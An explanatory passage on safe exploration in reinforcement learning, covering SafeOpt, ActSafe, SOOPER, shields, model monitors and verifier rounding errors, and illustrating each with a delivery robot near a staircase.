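Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into squares 20 metres across. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in a crater. Its initial belief about the terrain came from satellite height measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and it could measure nearby ground much more precisely as it drove.

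Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The measure of success was how much the *entropy*, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map fell.

| Exploration method | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The rover without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much. So a safety constraint can make exploration more productive as well as safer in an environment with traps. But a constraint of 0.98 applied to the averaged model did as badly as no constraint.

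Safe exploration at a level of 1.0 was impossible because the belief used normal distributions for the heights. These never completely rule out any height, so a way back from a square the rover had not measured could not be guaranteed.

These results show how much the rover learned, but not that a level of 0.98 meant a 98 per cent chance of getting back. Checking that would require counting how often rovers got stuck. By the rule of three, it would take about 150 independent runs in which no rover got stuck to support a 98 per cent level with 95 per cent confidence.

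### What the number leaves out

The safety level also depends on when the recall comes. In the Mars test, the recall had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming at each step. A plan certain to end in a trap after 4,000 steps would meet a level of 98 per cent, because the recall would probably come first. Replanning prevents the rover from carrying out such a plan to the end, because the recall becomes less likely to come first as the rover nears the trap.

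But the published algorithm replans with every move and treats the robot's current position as home each time, so each move can add a new 2 per cent risk that the robot can't get back to where that move began. If it took the full 2 per cent risk on each of 100 moves and the risks were independent, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of being able to retrace them all.

The belief may also be wrong. Suppose the rover's designers assume that it never slips on slopes below 5 degrees, but the real ground is loose sand, where it slips at 3 degrees. No environment in the belief contains such sand, so the calculation gives slipping there a probability of zero. Updating the belief can't correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

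Even a reasonable belief can produce a safety level that rests on very little evidence. Suppose a robot has recorded 1 slip in 50 tries on ramp A and 20 slips in 1,000 tries on ramp B. These counts include its prior belief, treated as if it were experience. Its expected risk on the next try is 2 per cent on both ramps. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) warns that an agent guided only by expected risk may choose an action whose risk is still very uncertain. The paper's method also estimates the spread of the agent's belief about the risk, and uses Cantelli's inequality to turn the average and the spread into an upper limit on the risk. The 95 per cent limits are 10.5 per cent for ramp A and 3.9 per cent for ramp B, so a robot that must keep its risk below 5 per cent would choose B.

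When the risk covers several steps, Mitta and colleagues estimate the spread with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the risk as a straight-line function of the transition probabilities. This works well when the belief is narrow but can be inaccurate early in learning, when the estimate matters most. The method also assumes that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe.

### Growing a set of safe settings

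*SafeOpt*, an algorithm published by Sui and colleagues in 2015, relies on smoothness instead of a belief about transitions. Suppose the delivery robot needs to learn how fast it can approach the stairs before braking. Let $f(x)$ be the robot's clearance from the edge, in centimetres, after it brakes from $x$ centimetres per second, and let the smallest acceptable clearance be $h=5$. The robot's engineers already know that 30 is a safe speed, so it forms the *initial safe set* that SafeOpt needs to begin.

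After each trial, a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* produces an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ of the clearance at every speed and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$, which is small near the speeds already tried and larger elsewhere. SafeOpt builds a confidence band from them,

$$\mu_t(x)\pm\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $\beta_t$ should be large enough that the whole true curve stays inside the band, throughout the experiment, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the lower edge of the band, and let $L$ be the most that the clearance can change when the speed changes by one unit. A new speed $x'$ joins the safe set if some speed $x$ already in the set satisfies

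$$\ell_t(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h.$$

With $L=2$ and a lower edge of 25 cm at speed 30, every speed up to 40 is safe, because $25-2\times 10=5$. If the robot then tries 40 and the lower edge there is 15 cm, the safe set extends to 45. SafeOpt chooses among the safe speeds that might be best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one where the band is widest. The original version uses one function for both performance and safety, while later versions allow separate functions.

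If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of never trying an unsafe setting and finding the best setting it can reach safely. It may miss a better setting on the far side of a dangerous range, since it never crosses one. If $L$ is wrong, the robot can fall. For example, if the robot's true clearance is 25 cm at speed 30 and shrinks by 4 cm for each extra unit of speed, its first trial at 40 takes it 15 cm over the edge.

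### Guessing the smoothness bound

The width of the band depends on a second number that the user has to supply. Each Gaussian process has a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the results at two settings should resemble each other. The kernel determines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and every function in it has a *norm*. The norm is roughly a measure of how large the function is and how sharply it varies. The user has to know a number $B$ that the norm of the true function does not exceed. One valid choice for the width is

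$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)},$$

where $R$ limits the noise in the measurements, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed by the model, and the matrix $K_t$ contains the kernel's similarities between the settings tried so far. Because $B$ is simply added, guessing 2.5 when the true norm is 10 makes the band 7.5 standard deviations too narrow on each side.

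Fiedler, Menn and colleagues write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants up to then used a rule of thumb instead of the formula, such as setting $\beta_t$ to 2, 3 or 4. These rules have worked in real applications, but the theorem does not cover them.

To see how often a band with $\beta_t=2$ fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the true function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. This number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

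A curve can leave the band without the algorithm trying anything unsafe, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function. With $\beta_t=2$, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. They then used the formula with $\delta=0.01$, which allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. SafeOpt failed in 1,338 runs when the norm was wrongly set to 2.5, more than 13 times the permitted number, and in none when the norm was correct. The experiments used a valid $L$ and the correct kernel, but a user cannot assume they have either.

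In practice, the true norm is unknown. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing it and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into a numerical upper bound, except in trivial cases. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if their safety depends on such a bound. Choosing a huge value for $B$ doesn't solve the problem, because the band may become so wide that no new setting qualifies as safe, and users who can't estimate the norm can't tell whether a value is huge.

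The function must also belong to the kernel's space. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that SafeOpt can aim for no violations only because it makes this assumption. Choosing the right family of kernels isn't always enough. Fiedler and colleagues note that a function can belong to one kernel's space but not another's, even when the two kernels differ only in length scale, the distance over which results are expected to stay similar.

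### Relying on a maximum slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety only on the maximum slope $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of measurement errors. Their algorithm is called *LoSBO*, for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. After measuring a value $y$ at setting $x$, it adds every setting $x'$ with

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h.$$

Suppose the robot measures a clearance of 27 cm at speed 30, its sensor error never exceeds $E$ = 2 cm, and $L$ is 2. The true clearance is then at least 25 cm at speed 30, and so at least 5 cm at speed 40. These bounds are certain if $L$ and $E$ are right. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe speed to try next, but a badly chosen band can only slow the robot's learning. With this separation, SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable setting no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual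 cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that users don't know $L$ or $E$ either, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. It estimates the norm from data and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, because too low a bound can lead to unsafe trials and too high a bound makes the algorithm overcautious.

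The objection is fair, but a maximum slope has a practical advantage. An engineer can use a robot's weight and the grip of its wheels to reason about how much its braking distance changes with speed, whereas nobody has comparable intuitions about a norm. Estimating either the maximum slope or the norm from trials is risky, as Fiedler and colleagues point out for $L$, because those trials must already be safe. A robot tested only at low speeds on a dry floor may produce a gentle curve even if its wheels would suddenly lose grip at higher speeds. Anyone estimating from such data has to assume that the untested part of the curve is like the tested part.

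### From settings to states

The same idea can apply to places as well as settings. The 2016 study of a rover near a crater used a Gaussian process to predict how safe each state was from the states already visited. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the study also set $\beta_t$ to 2, so the theorem did not cover its experiments. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues write in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that extending the idea to places assumes the agent already knows where each action leads and has a predefined measure of safety. Both assumptions are restrictive in an unfamiliar building.

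Their own algorithm does without a Gaussian process, a known map of transitions or a safety measure. The agent starts with a set of safe states and known routes between them. It then assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If action $a'$ in state $s'$ led to $s''$, then action $a$ in state $s$ must lead to somewhere within a distance of

$$L_s\,d(s,s')+L_a\,d(a,a')$$

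from $s''$, where $d$ measures distance and the constants $L_s$ and $L_a$ are supplied by the user. Each past observation gives a circle of this kind, and the result of the new action must lie where all the circles overlap. If the whole overlap lies inside the safe set, the action is safe. Any state with such an action joins the safe set, because the agent can get back from it.

For example, suppose $L_s$ is 1.5 and the robot has previously rolled forward from a point 10 cm from its present position. If it rolls forward now, it will end up within 15 cm of where it ended up before. A second observation may narrow the possible end points to a small patch of floor. The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it holds only if the environment is deterministic and the constants are large enough. Bıyık and colleagues assume that someone has estimated the constants beforehand.

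They describe the similarity assumption as mild and naturally satisfied in most domains. A staircase is an exception, because a 1 cm difference in starting position can determine whether the robot stops on the landing or falls 3 metres. $L_s$ would therefore have to be at least 300, and an observation made 10 cm away would place the result only within 30 metres, which is almost useless to the robot. With a smaller constant the robot could explore efficiently, but the proof would not apply at the edge. Mitta and colleagues make a similar criticism of García and Fernández's method, which copies a safe baseline policy and also assumes that nearby states are about equally safe.

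### Planning for the worst plausible model

SafeOpt and its descendants work when there are only a handful of settings to tune, but a modern policy may depend on thousands of numbers or on camera images. *ActSafe* learns a model of the environment's dynamics and uses it to evaluate whole policies. At each stage it keeps a set of plausible models and calculates a policy's expected cost under the worst of them. If that cost is within the limit, the policy is safe to try. It first chooses safe policies that visit the parts of the environment where the model is most uncertain. This shrinks the set of plausible models, so more policies qualify as safe. After this exploration, it chooses safe policies that maximise reward.

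As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including during learning. The theorem requires at least one policy already known to be safe. The dynamics must have a limited slope and normally distributed noise, and they must lie in the space of a known kernel with a bounded norm. This bound on the norm is the same kind of bound that users of SafeOpt can't supply.

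The theorem also gives a number of exploration episodes that is enough to reach a nearly optimal policy. This number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. According to As and colleagues, the version they analyse is hard to implement when states and actions are continuous, and they tested practical versions of it.

The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian processes to control a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. ActSafe incurred no penalties for unsafe behaviour in ten episodes of learning on either task. A variant that used only the average model and ignored its uncertainty was unsafe. This showed in continuous motion the same danger of averaging that Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had shown on a grid of squares.

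For tasks with camera images from Safety Gym, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained to predict the same thing. The set of plausible models then consists of just those networks, and the measure of uncertainty is how much their predictions differ. The theorem requires the true dynamics to be in the plausible set with high probability, but a handful of trained networks will almost never include one that matches the true dynamics exactly. If all the networks make the same mistake about a wet floor, the measured uncertainty will be low even though their predictions are wrong.

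The ActSafe paper describes it as impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network and no other prior knowledge, so each agent first had 200,000 warm-up steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The paper compares this to collecting data under supervision. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the cost limit much less than CPO and two other methods did, with slightly lower rewards than one of them. The experiment therefore supports a claim about learning after a warm-up, while the theorem covers learning from the first episode.

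### Falling back on a cautious policy

A more recent method replaces the unsafe warm-up with a policy that is cautious from the start. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, get this policy from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, *SOOPER*, then lets the agent try a new policy. Before each action, *SOOPER* adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

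Suppose the limit is 25 and the delivery robot has already incurred a cost of 10. It considers a shortcut, after which the cautious policy would be expected to incur another 8. If the model's uncertainty adds a penalty of 5, the total is 23 and the robot can go ahead. With a penalty of 8, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. (The example leaves out discounting.)

Wendl and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best safe policy goes to zero, so the agent can earn reward while it is still exploring. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, known limits on the slopes and a known bound on the norm. The uncertainty estimates must also be *calibrated*, meaning that the true dynamics stay within the stated margins of error with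 the stated probability.

The cautious policy must meet the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. The second condition is hard to meet because the new policy may lead the agent to states the cautious policy would never have visited. For example, a driver who always takes the main road may be safe there but not know how to get out of a muddy field.

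The size of the uncertainty penalty shows how far practice is from the proof. The proof multiplies the model's standard deviation by

$$\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise, and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest possible cost per step and a constant of the kernel. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n=9$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the factor is about 7,900. A model uncertainty of 0.0032 at a single step would then use up a limit of 25, and the robot would hardly ever leave its cautious policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues varied the factor as a setting. On the pole-and-cart task, higher values kept the agent within the limit consistently, while lower values brought more reward.

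The experiments again used neural ensembles. On five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy with one version of the physics and then let SOOPER learn with another. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five, and its rewards matched or exceeded those of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when the researchers disturbed the agent's actions with random noise of a kind the theorem does not cover.

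They then used SOOPER to train a remote-controlled race car to drive round three tyres to a goal. The cautious policy came from a simulator. By the end of training, the car earned about twice that policy's reward, and the reported costs stayed within the limit throughout. The test matters because the real car's tyres, delays and sensors do not follow the simulator's equations.

Wendl and colleagues write that the ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. The low costs support this only indirectly, since a very cautious starting policy can keep an agent safe even if its uncertainty estimates are poor. The costs are also averages, over 128 trajectories per measurement in most of the simulated tests and over five training runs on the car. Even if all five car runs stayed within the limit, the true share of runs that break it could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

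## Do formal proofs and shields make a learning agent absolutely safe?

SOOPER hands control to its cautious policy when an estimate of future cost reaches the limit, and that estimate may be wrong. A *shield* relies on a proof instead. It uses a model of the environment to check each action the agent proposes, and replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a stated rule. If the model includes everything the environment can do, the agent never breaks the rule during or after learning. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost. It still isn't absolute safety, because a proof about a model applies to a building only if the building behaves as the model allows.

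### Building a shield for the staircase

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield before learning starts. The designer first writes the safety rule in a formal language such as linear temporal logic. For the delivery robot, the rule is "never roll over the edge of the stairs". Yang and colleagues proved that samples alone can't guarantee such a rule in every environment, so the designer supplies the missing knowledge as a model.

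The model can be coarse. It must list every state that could follow each action, but it doesn't need their probabilities. Suppose a corridor is a row of squares ending at the stairs. At each step, the robot moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares towards the stairs, and its speed can change by at most 1 between steps. Its state is its current speed and the number of squares left in front of it. It falls if it moves more squares than are left.

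The designer then computes the states from which the robot can keep the rule forever. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$. The computation starts with $W_0$, the set of all states in which the robot has not fallen, and repeats

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\ \text{for some action } a\}$$

until nothing changes. The first round removes the states in which the robot is bound to fall on its next move. These are speed 2 with no squares left, and speed 3 with one square left or none, since a braking robot still moves 1 or 2 squares. The second round removes speed 3 with two squares left. From there the robot can brake and reach the last square at speed 2, but the first round has already removed that state. The third round removes nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues call the set that remains the *winning region*, because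 the computation treats the environment as an opponent who may always choose the worst possible outcome.

Finally, the shield blocks every action that could take the robot out of the winning region. For example, it stops a robot at speed 2 with five squares left from speeding up, because the robot would then have two squares left at speed 3. The robot would not fall until its third move, but after the first it could no longer prevent the fall.

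Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. The inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and once open it must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it can add up to 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93. The game between the shield and the tank had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

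Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that nothing the agent did later would be sure to prevent. A designer who finds the shield too strict therefore needs a model that rules out more environments.

### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

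Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods that offer such proofs by how they correct the agent. In *action masking*, the agent can choose only from the set of safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. In *action replacement*, it proposes any action it likes, and the method substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal $a$:

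$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\|a'-a\|^2.$$

Suppose the robot's policy favours driving at 0.9 metres per second where the highest safe speed is 0.6. Masking removes 0.9 from its options. Replacement might stop the robot, if the substitute action is always to brake. Projection slows it to 0.6, which is closest to the policy's choice but requires solving an optimisation problem at every correction.

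Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark had two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). In a 2022 version of the study, which used only the pendulum, they report that only the provably safe methods guaranteed safety. This claim rests on the proof behind each method, because a clean test record cannot guarantee safety by itself.

Replacement performed best on both tasks, although it is comparatively simple to build. Training also went better when the agent lost some reward each time the safety check intervened.

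Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to reward an agent when the shield replaces an unsafe action. The algorithm can punish the agent for proposing the action, or it can give the proposal whatever reward the substitute earned. In the second case the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. A robot trained this way may head for the stairs at full speed because the shield has always slowed it down. Punishment makes this less likely but does not guarantee that the final policy is safe by itself, so with either option the shield has to stay on after training.

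Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank, the Atari game *Seaquest* and robots in two grid worlds. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests, since they wasted less time on mistakes.

In *Seaquest* the agent steers a submarine, which has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent saw only the screen images, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate its distance from the stairs using cameras and other sensors. If it estimates that it has five squares left when it has four, its shield will correctly calculate which actions are safe with five squares left, even though the robot has only four.

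### One puddle outside the model

The theorem for shields can be stated in one line. For every environment $M$ that the model covers and every policy $\pi$ that acts through the shield,

$$\Pr_{M,\pi}(\text{the agent never breaks the rule})=1.$$

The result covers any learning algorithm, even a very bad one. But suppose the corridor has a puddle and the model includes only dry floors. On the puddle, the brakes fail for one step, so the robot keeps its speed. The shield allows speed 3 with three squares left, because on a dry floor the robot can brake to 2, then to 1, and then stop. If it brakes on the puddle, it moves three squares instead of two, reaches the last square at speed 3, and then falls whatever it does, even though the shield approved every action.

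The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues construct stops blocking anything once the environment does something the model rules out, because their game counts as won from that point. They need this convention because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. Without it, the environment, which is the opponent in the game, could win by violating the model, and there would be no winning region to compute.

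The designer can add the puddle to the model and recompute the shield. The next table shows how many squares the robot must have remaining at each speed under three models of the brakes.

| Speed | Brakes always work | Brakes may fail on one step | Brakes may fail on any step |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No distance is enough |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | No distance is enough |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | No distance is enough |

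Allowing for one failure doubles the distance needed at the highest speed. If any number of failures is allowed, the only safe behaviour is to stand still, because the computation ignores how unlikely a long run of failures is. The designer therefore has to decide which events to treat as possible. No calculation inside the model can check the assumption that the brakes fail at most once, because it is about wheels, floors and cleaners, and a second puddle would invalidate the new proof as the first invalidated the old one.

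Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because a shield can't be built without some knowledge of which actions are unsafe in which states. In the example of the two buildings whose ramps looked identical, the model has to cover both buildings to keep the robot off the ramp. If it covers only the harmless one, the shield lets the robot drive into the storeroom.

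### Shields built on estimates

A designer can use probabilities instead of only separating possible events from impossible ones. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a *robust MDP*, in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in a given set. The method assigns every state a number $\beta$, an upper bound on the chance of breaking the rule from that state under the worst probabilities in the set. If $\beta$ is at most $p$ in the starting state, the shielded agent keeps the rule with probability at least $1-p$ in every environment that the robust MDP describes. The possibility of a long run of brake failures then no longer stops the robot from moving, as long as such a run is improbable enough.

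The set of probabilities usually comes from data. Suppose engineers send the robot across a damp landing 3,000 times and see no slips. By the rule of three, they can be 95 per cent confident that it slips at most once in 1,000 crossings. They put this slip rate into the model as an upper bound and compute a shield with $p=0.01$, which limits the chance of a fall to 1 per cent if the bound is correct. There is up to a 5 per cent chance that the trials produced a bound that is too low, in which case the 1 per cent limit may not hold. Adding the two risks, the engineers can promise only that the chance of a fall is at most 6 per cent.

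The same is true of the yes-or-no models that ordinary shields use. These models must include every behaviour of the real system, and a model learned from data does so only with some probability. The shield's logic is still sound, but it now relies on a statistical estimate, which rare events make difficult.

### Monitors that check the model

A common reply to the puddle example is that a program can watch for departures from the model while the robot is running. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built an agent with two such monitors. Before each action, the *controller monitor* acts like a shield and allows only actions that the proof covers. After each action, the *model monitor* checks whether the observed change could have happened in the model. A theorem prover derives both monitors from the safety proof, so an engineer doesn't have to guess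 what to check.

In the corridor, the dry-floor model implies that a robot braking from speed 3 to speed 2 moves exactly two squares. If it moves three, the model monitor raises an alarm. If the robot had ten squares left when it braked, the alarm comes in time for it to stop. If it had three, it is already on the last square at speed 3 when the alarm comes. A model monitor can detect a departure from the model only after it has happened, so it protects the robot only if the robot can survive the first departure. The monitor must also be able to measure the departure. One that compares positions and speeds would detect a puddle once the wheels slid, but it would not detect a pane of glass until the robot hit it.

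Once the alarm has gone off, Fulton and Platzer's agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to the states that the model describes. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) calls this recovery learning, and notes that the agent can still use information from the safety proof where the proof no longer applies. That seems better than having no plan, since the agent can at least use the proof to identify which states to aim for. But it is once again learning by trial and error in conditions that the model does not describe.

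In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer write that no existing approach, including their own, gave a formal guarantee once the assumptions about the environment were violated. Their new method starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and allows only actions that are safe under all of them. The agent discards a model whenever an observation contradicts it.

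For a vehicle that brakes at rate $B$ from speed $v$, the proof requires a distance from the obstacle of more than

$$\frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and has two models of how it brakes. In the dry-floor model, it slows by 2 metres per second every second and needs 25 centimetres to stop. In the wet-floor model, it slows by 0.5 metres per second every second and needs a metre. At first it must therefore stay more than a metre from the stairs. It can test its brakes at the far end of the corridor, and if they work as the dry-floor model predicts, it drops the wet-floor model and may go closer. One version of the algorithm deliberately chooses safe actions that would tell the remaining models apart.

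Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car in front. An unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations and avoided 204 crashes that their 2018 method did not. The factor changed between episodes but stayed constant within each one, and the experiments assumed that the true model was among the candidates.

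A floor that is dry in the corridor and wet at the landing fits neither of the robot's two models. The robot would test its brakes on the dry part, rule out the wet-floor model and then slide at the landing. Fulton and Platzer partly deal with this by restoring the full list of models at the start of each subtask, as when a car leaves an intersection and approaches a pedestrian crossing. A robot that restored its list at the landing would keep its metre of distance there, but its designer has to know in advance where conditions can change. Adding more models makes it more likely that one is accurate, but it also leaves fewer actions that are safe under all of them, and the method needs at least one such action in every state.

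### Verified on paper, wrong on the machine

A proof about the mathematics may also fail to hold for the computer that runs the agent. Fulton and Platzer translated their monitors into Python by hand for the experiments, although they say the code can be generated in a verified way. An even smaller discrepancy between the mathematics and the computer can matter when the proof concerns a neural network.

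A designer may instead try to prove that the network itself, without a shield, never picks a dangerous action. A program called a *verifier* calculates limits on the network's output for a range of inputs, such as every sensor reading the robot could have within 25 centimetres of the stairs. If the limits show that the network always brakes there, the network passes.

Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation. The order of operations can then change the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of

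$$2^{53}+1-2^{53},$$

which comes to 0 in a common number format if the computer works from left to right and rounds down. The 1 is too small to register next to such a large number. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 last, it gets the correct answer, 1. A network that brakes when this sum is positive would brake on one machine and drive on with another, even though its weights are the same.

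Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed techniques that efficiently find cases in which rounding error makes a verifier's certificate false, and used them to find such cases for two real verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that even the verifiers researchers had called sound make the mistake of proving their limits for the full-precision network instead of the one people deploy. *TAO* (2025) adds that a deployed network can produce slightly different outputs for the same input, because the software that runs it can combine or reorder operations differently from one run to the next.

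Verifiers can allow for rounding by covering every result it could produce. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a verifier that replaces the coefficients in its bounds with intervals. It rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, then widens the interval to include the results of every possible order of operations. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on a network's maximum slope.

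Rounding is one of the easiest gaps between a model and reality to close, because a published standard defines what each arithmetic operation must return, while no such standard defines how a floor behaves after cleaning.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems in general on the same principles. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the corridor, the world model is the list of possible moves, the specification is the rule about the edge, and the verifier is the computation of the winning region. The guarantee doesn't have to be certain, and the world model can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them.

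The obvious difficulty is the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, it should include every future effect of the system and its surroundings that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Fulton and Platzer had already written in 2018 that verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model", that even the best models are incomplete, and that detailed physical models are expensive to develop and often intractable to verify. They had in mind cars and similar machines, whose motion follows known equations, but nobody has comparable equations for how people will react to an AI system that gives advice or writes software.

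A sceptic can therefore object that a detailed model may be impossible to verify. A coarse model is easier to verify, but to be true it may have to allow so many possibilities that the only provably safe system is one that does nothing, as with brakes that can fail on any step.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. This is a good answer for many machines. To keep a robot off the stairs, its designer has to know the lowest friction the floor can have, but not what is in the parcels or why the floor is wet. The designer can choose a friction limit low enough to cover any plausible floor and still have a useful robot.

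Formal proofs and shields give a weaker guarantee when the specification concerns something like harm to people, because almost anything the system does could be relevant. Using a probability distribution over world models avoids having to choose one, but it yields a safety level of the kind Moldovan and Abbeel calculate, which is only as reliable as the beliefs behind the distribution. The verifier only compares the system with the world model, so checking the model against the world takes observation and experiment.

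The disagreement is therefore about whether people can state assumptions for a particular use that are broad enough to be true but narrow enough that the system can still act. That looks achievable for a valve or a robot in a corridor, but it is only a conjecture that such assumptions exist for an AI system with a wide range of tasks.

Recent work addresses this mostly through learned world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should refine a predictive model of its environment while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It describes the evidence for this approach as emerging. Researchers can already train world models whose abstraction error they can measure, and in some cases can use learned models to guarantee that an update will not make a policy worse. An agent built this way would need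 less modelling by hand. But if the error is measured in situations the agent has already met, it is weak evidence of how accurate the model will be in new ones.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, warns that accurate prediction does not by itself make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes, remembers or predicts can lead to an unsafe decision and persist when the model is updated. For instance, a learned model could predict 99.9 per cent of the delivery robot's movements correctly and make all its mistakes on the wet landing. A shield computed from that model would let the robot approach the stairs at speed 3 with three squares left.

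## Why does protection cover only the risks that were specified?

A shield enforces only the rule its designer wrote. Even with a perfect model of the building, a shield with the rule "never roll over the edge of the stairs" keeps the delivery robot off the staircase but doesn't stop it from pushing a cleaning trolley across a fire exit. Each of the other methods also protects only against its *specified risk class*, which is the set of harms, disturbances and adversaries included in its definitions.

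A *harm* is an outcome that people want to prevent. A *disturbance* is a way the environment may differ from what the agent expects. An *adversary* is someone who tampers with what the agent observes or learns from, and designers often use an imagined adversary to represent the worst possible sensor errors. The table shows one specification of each kind for the delivery robot, and something that each specification does not cover.

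| Kind of risk | What the designers specify | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A cost of 1 for each collision with a person | The robot pushes a trolley across a fire exit |
| Disturbance | Floors on which the brakes slow the robot by 1 to 4 metres per second every second | A tall, heavy parcel makes the robot tip over when it brakes |
| Adversary | Camera errors that shift the robot's estimate of its position by at most 5 cm | A visitor moves one of the robot's floor markers by 2 metres |

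Every guarantee based on these specifications can still be true when the accident happens.

### Harms that carry no cost

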